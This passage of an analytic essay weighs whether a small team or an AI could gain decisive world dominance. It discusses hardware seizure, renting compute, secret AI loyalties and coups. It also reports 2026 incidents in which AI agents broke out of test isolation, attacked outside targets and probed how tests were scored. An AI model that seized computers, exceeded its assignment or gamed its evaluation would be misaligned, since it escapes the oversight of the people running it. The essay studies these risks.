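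Byrnes doubts that governments could enforce such restrictions, because the researchers he worries about are testing ideas on small programs and publishing the results, which he thinks would be extremely hard to regulate. He thinks knowing where the big data centres are would help governments only slightly. He also complains that campaigns against large language models can help these researchers, who present their own work as a safer alternative.

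### What would change the odds?

The small-team forecast would become more plausible if a program trained on a few chips beat leading language models at many unrelated tasks, without special training for each. The evidence would be even stronger if the program learned a new job from about as much experience as a person needs. A simulation of the cortex that could do something useful would support Byrnes's account of the brain, as would a long period in which language models stopped improving despite rising investment.

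By Byrnes's own test, he would be wrong about what language models can do if they started a large company and ran it without help. The small-team forecast would also be less plausible if a company's language models discovered a new kind of AI, or if that AI needed a large cluster for several years before anyone could run it with little computing power.

A few more years without a breakthrough would be much weaker evidence. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before it becomes superintelligent, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 2050.

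## Would a lead in AI give one group decisive advantage?

A small team that found a far more capable kind of AI would still have only a few people and a few computers, while governments have armies and some companies have hundreds of thousands of AI chips. To dominate the world, the team would have to get well ahead before anyone caught up, and then turn its lead into power.

### How a lead could become dominance

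In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared technological competition to a bicycle race. Followers save effort by copying the leader, as cyclists do by sheltering behind the rider in front. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the technology to use them. The leader might also sabotage its competitors or stop its secrets from leaking, which would be easier for a project that relied on AI workers because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

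A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to become superintelligent. If one project starts six months ahead of another, it has a superintelligence after 12 months, while its rival reaches crossover only after 15. The leader is still six months ahead, but during those six months nobody else has a comparable system.

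Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. The slower country was between one month and five years behind. Even a one-month lead would last longer than a takeoff of a few days.

He also gave an example closer to the basement scenario. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered two of the main ideas behind modern encryption and kept them secret, but academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. The case shows that a small group can hide a valuable mathematical discovery for several years, but also that other people may find it anyway and that a secret advantage in one field doesn't bring power over everyone else.

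A group with a decisive strategic advantage would also have to want to use it. Bostrom thought people would often hold back, because they dislike large gambles, follow moral rules or can't predict what would happen next. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could later push out the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could push out the other 15, so each of the original 100 might prefer to keep the existing rules. A single AI acting for itself would not have this problem, so Bostrom thought it more likely than a human group to take control.

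### Proteins and unused opportunities

Hanson doubted that an AI could take over the world with "a few mail-order proteins". Yudkowsky replied, in part, that ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, can also copy themselves.

Self-copying matters because it would let a tiny factory grow very quickly. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If a machine of that weight and its copies doubled in number every hour and never ran out of materials, together they would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or two and a half days.

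Hanson and Yudkowsky had this exchange under a post in which Hanson questioned whether advanced manufacturing would become small and local. Large plants are often cheaper to run per unit of output. For plants that process bulk materials, output rises roughly with volume and cost with surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Hanson added that many manufacturers don't fully know how they achieve their quality, and rely on skilled workers because they can't automate their work. He argued that if manufacturing was less local, an AI would find it harder to build what it needed in secret.

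The cover stories and bribes Yudkowsky imagined might keep the AI's orders secret, but they wouldn't give it the missing knowledge. If nobody has written down how to make something work, even a very intelligent AI might have to learn by experiment. If each delivery took three days, as Yudkowsky assumed, the AI could order and test parts at most ten times in a month. His scenario therefore requires an AI that can get a new industry working in very few attempts.

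Byrnes makes an argument in *Foom & Doom 1* that doesn't depend on any particular technology. He borrows the term "free energy" for unused opportunities to gain power, such as profitable businesses nobody has started, computers nobody has hacked or secured, and people a skilled manipulator could win over. How much free energy there is depends on who is looking. A stock market might offer many easy profits to a superintelligence but none to an ordinary investor.

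Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities first, leaving little for a dangerous one. Companies did this on a small scale in 2026 when they used Claude Mythos Preview to fix software flaws that attackers could otherwise have exploited. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He thinks a superintelligence could still outbid or crush all the AIs of ordinary human ability, even if they had been spreading around the world for five years before it arrived. He expects the same result if AI advances in three steps or even five, because at least one step would be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

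Whether he is right depends on the size of the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence is a million times as capable as today's AI on some scale. The more steps there are, the smaller each one has to be:

| Number of equal steps | Gain at each step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 16 times |
| 20 | 2 times |

An AI 16 times as capable as all its competitors might well overpower them, but one only twice as capable might not, especially if its competitors have many more computers. Byrnes considers progress in such small steps implausible for the new kind of AI he describes. Language models have progressed in many small steps, so his argument applies much less well to them.

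### Could a gradual takeoff be decisive?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could come to dominate the world even without a sudden leap. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over.

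He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In an air battle between planes built 30 years apart, he expected the newer ones to keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be.

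Britain tried to keep its industrial inventions to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled plans and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, since it would have far fewer people to watch than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. It could also fund itself with investors' money instead of selling its best technology. In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and keep their discoveries secret while still benefiting from everyone else's.

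One of his examples contains an arithmetic error. He equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but half a year multiplied by 10 to 100 is 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal 30 years only if progress became at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the rivals begin to discover 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put it only about five weeks ahead. It would need 1,000 secrets to remain a year ahead.

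He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up on a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. If most of the ideas come from public research, the projects are like cars pushed by a strong wind. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks a lot.

The same question applies to the lags measured in 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and the best open-weight models were about four months, or 5 points, behind. The table shows what could happen if progress became ten times as fast.

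| Speed of progress | Follower's lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months | 5 |
| 150 points a year | 4 months | 50 |
| 150 points a year | 6 weeks | 17 |
| 150 points a year | 12 days | 5 |

A gap of 50 points would be larger than the gap of about 41 between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three and a half years later. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. But if followers also became ten times as fast at catching up, the gap would still be 5 points.

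Followers would probably speed up by less than that. They could use their own AI to reproduce a rival's methods, but hiring the rival's staff, obtaining chips and training a large model might still take months. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review similarly argued that spying and leaks, which depend on people, might not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this could help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect he had missed. He still thought decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies.

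Even if this argument is correct, it gives little reason to think a small team could gain decisive advantage. Kokotajlo wrote in the review that a corporation doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. Christiano told him that a major country might pull far ahead of the others, but a company probably would not. A team of ten with a few chips would do much less than 30% of the world's research, so during a gradual takeoff it would depend almost entirely on ideas that its rivals also had.

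### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Catching up took the Soviet Union four years even though its spies had worked inside the American project. This lead was very long by the standards of the AI industry, but the United States did not use it to take over the world.

According to Bostrom, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both supported an American nuclear attack, or the threat of one, to stop other countries from building bombs. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency and required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because opponents could easily have outvoted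 the Soviet Union.

In the discussion Grace hosted on Bostrom's book, participants disagreed about whether force would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly building more. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing several cities would not have crippled it, and might have led Stalin to occupy the rest of Europe.

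It is therefore unclear whether the United States ever had a decisive advantage. No other country had nuclear weapons, but the United States had only a few, and although they could destroy cities, they couldn't be used to govern a country. A third participant suggested that an AI less afraid of risk might have gambled on a war that the Americans were unwilling to start. Bostrom thought that people would also be more tempted to act if their technology let them disarm every other country without killing anyone.

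The country with the monopoly was already a great power, so the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a better precedent for a small team. A participant in Grace's discussion said a few hundred men had twice defeated millions. Others replied that European diseases had helped the Spaniards, as had large numbers of local people who rebelled against their rulers. Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, didn't think this weakened the comparison. He suggested that an AI could also gain power by advising one side in a human war.

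Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a similar comparison for countries and allows that a superintelligence might give its owner a "wonder weapon" that could get past every enemy defence and disable the enemy's command systems.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed about to give that rival a monopoly on power. The threat of sabotage might discourage anyone from trying. The threat works best against large projects, since governments can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they can't sabotage a team of ten in a basement if they don't know it exists. If they did find the team, its members couldn't defend themselves unless their AI was already extremely powerful.

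### Copies need chips

A better method lets a small team do more with each chip, but the team still has few chips. Suppose it has eight, and each can run one copy of its AI. If a company with 200,000 chips learns the method, it can run 25,000 times as many copies. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, the company would need only 21 minutes to do what takes the team a year. Most work doesn't divide that well, but the company would still have an overwhelming advantage.

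Yudkowsky gave one reason to be careful with such comparisons. Four chimpanzees are not equal to one human, he pointed out, and a thousand scientists who have each read part of a field's research are not equal to one who has read and understood all of it. A team with a much better AI might therefore beat a company running many more copies of a worse one. But once the company had the same method, it could use its chips to build a larger mind as well as to run more copies.

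The number of chips matters even before anyone else learns the secret. Byrnes describes a superintelligence as roughly a million very fast copies of John von Neumann working together. He expects a team to train the AI on about ten H100s, but the team would need far more to run a million copies, even at ordinary human speed. The table counts only arithmetic, not memory. It is based on Byrnes's two estimates of the brain's computing speed, Cannell's higher estimate, and an H100 speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

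| Computation needed for one human-speed mind (FLOP per second) | Minds on eight H100s | H100s needed for a million minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 80 | 100,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | Fewer than 1 | 10 million |

If the lowest estimate is right, the team would have the equivalent of a large research institute. If the middle estimate is right, it would have the equivalent of 80 brilliant people working around the clock. They could probably earn a great deal of money, but the largest AI companies already employ thousands of people. To have the equivalent of a million people, the team or its AI would have to obtain about 100,000 more chips.

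### Renting or seizing more machines

Yudkowsky answered that the AI could get more hardware once it was running. The brains of human ancestors grew roughly fivefold over about five million years, while an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. It might do this by taking over poorly defended computers, which he thought would require a lot of patient code reading but perhaps not genius. It could then defend those machines against other AIs, leaving less hardware for its rivals.

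The legal method was to rent more computing power. He imagined an AI that could pay its bills with the earnings from only half of the computing power it rented. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and an AI running on it earns $4. If the AI spends all its earnings on renting chips, it can double its hardware each time it gets paid. Starting with eight chips and getting paid once a week, it would have more than 200,000 after 15 weeks.

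By then the rent would be over $400,000 an hour. The AI would also face the obstacles Cannell pointed out, a shortage of chips to rent and owners who watch their largest systems closely. Renting could turn a small team into a large company, but probably not quickly and secretly enough for a basement takeover.

Stealing computing power would be cheaper than buying it, but less useful if it came from personal computers. A typical laptop can do perhaps a thousandth as many operations a second as an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 100 million laptops. The laptops would also exchange data much more slowly than chips in the same building. The AI would do better to break into data centres, though these are closely watched.

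In 2026 AI models reached computers they were not supposed to access. In July, during a test of their cyber abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to gain power. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software made by one of the models had run on 15 systems.

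Controlled tests by AISI, the British government institute, gave similar results. According to The Next Web, AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that an AI might break into other computers without being superintelligent. They also show that people can be slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and lasted about three days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, by which time a takeoff lasting less than nine days could have been over.

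But breaking into a system is much easier than using it to run an AI for weeks while its owner tries to get it back. None of these reports describes a model that took over a large number of AI chips and kept them. The agents also came from two of the richest AI companies and ran on those companies' hardware. Nothing similar has happened with an AI that a small team built for itself.

A small team might also be unable to control its own AI. In these incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did things that nobody had asked them to do, even though both companies have thousands of employees. If a small team's AI took over enough computers to become powerful, the AI might gain the decisive advantage instead of the team.

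### A few people in charge of a large company

A small group could avoid the shortage of chips by taking control of an organisation that already has them. Kokotajlo suggested something like this in his review. He imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, political campaigns and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than going to war with it. He usually assumed that AIs had already taken over the company.

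Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to overthrow the government of an established democracy. The AI they consider is better than the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. According to Forethought's summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

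At present even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. For example, a military robot might pass every security test and still obey the person who arranged its training.
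- A few senior people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves, and use it to gain more and more influence until they were able to seize control.

Loyal AI workers would also remove much of the mistrust that Bostrom thought would hold back human conspirators. A plot that once needed a hundred people might need only three, so fewer people could betray it or expect a share of power afterwards.

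The group in this scenario could be as small as the team in the basement, but it would start with far more. Its members don't need to discover anything, because thousands of employees have already built the AI. They have legal authority and the chips of a large company or a government, and they may already supply the AI that the armed forces use. At first they would need to overpower only their own country's institutions, not the whole world, and a lead of a few months might be long enough for that.

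The safeguards also differ, because inspectors would first have to find a basement project, while the locations of the large AI companies are already known. Davidson and colleagues recommend that these companies have their models checked for secret loyalties and give several separate groups access to the best ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that no single company's leaders could control all of those systems.
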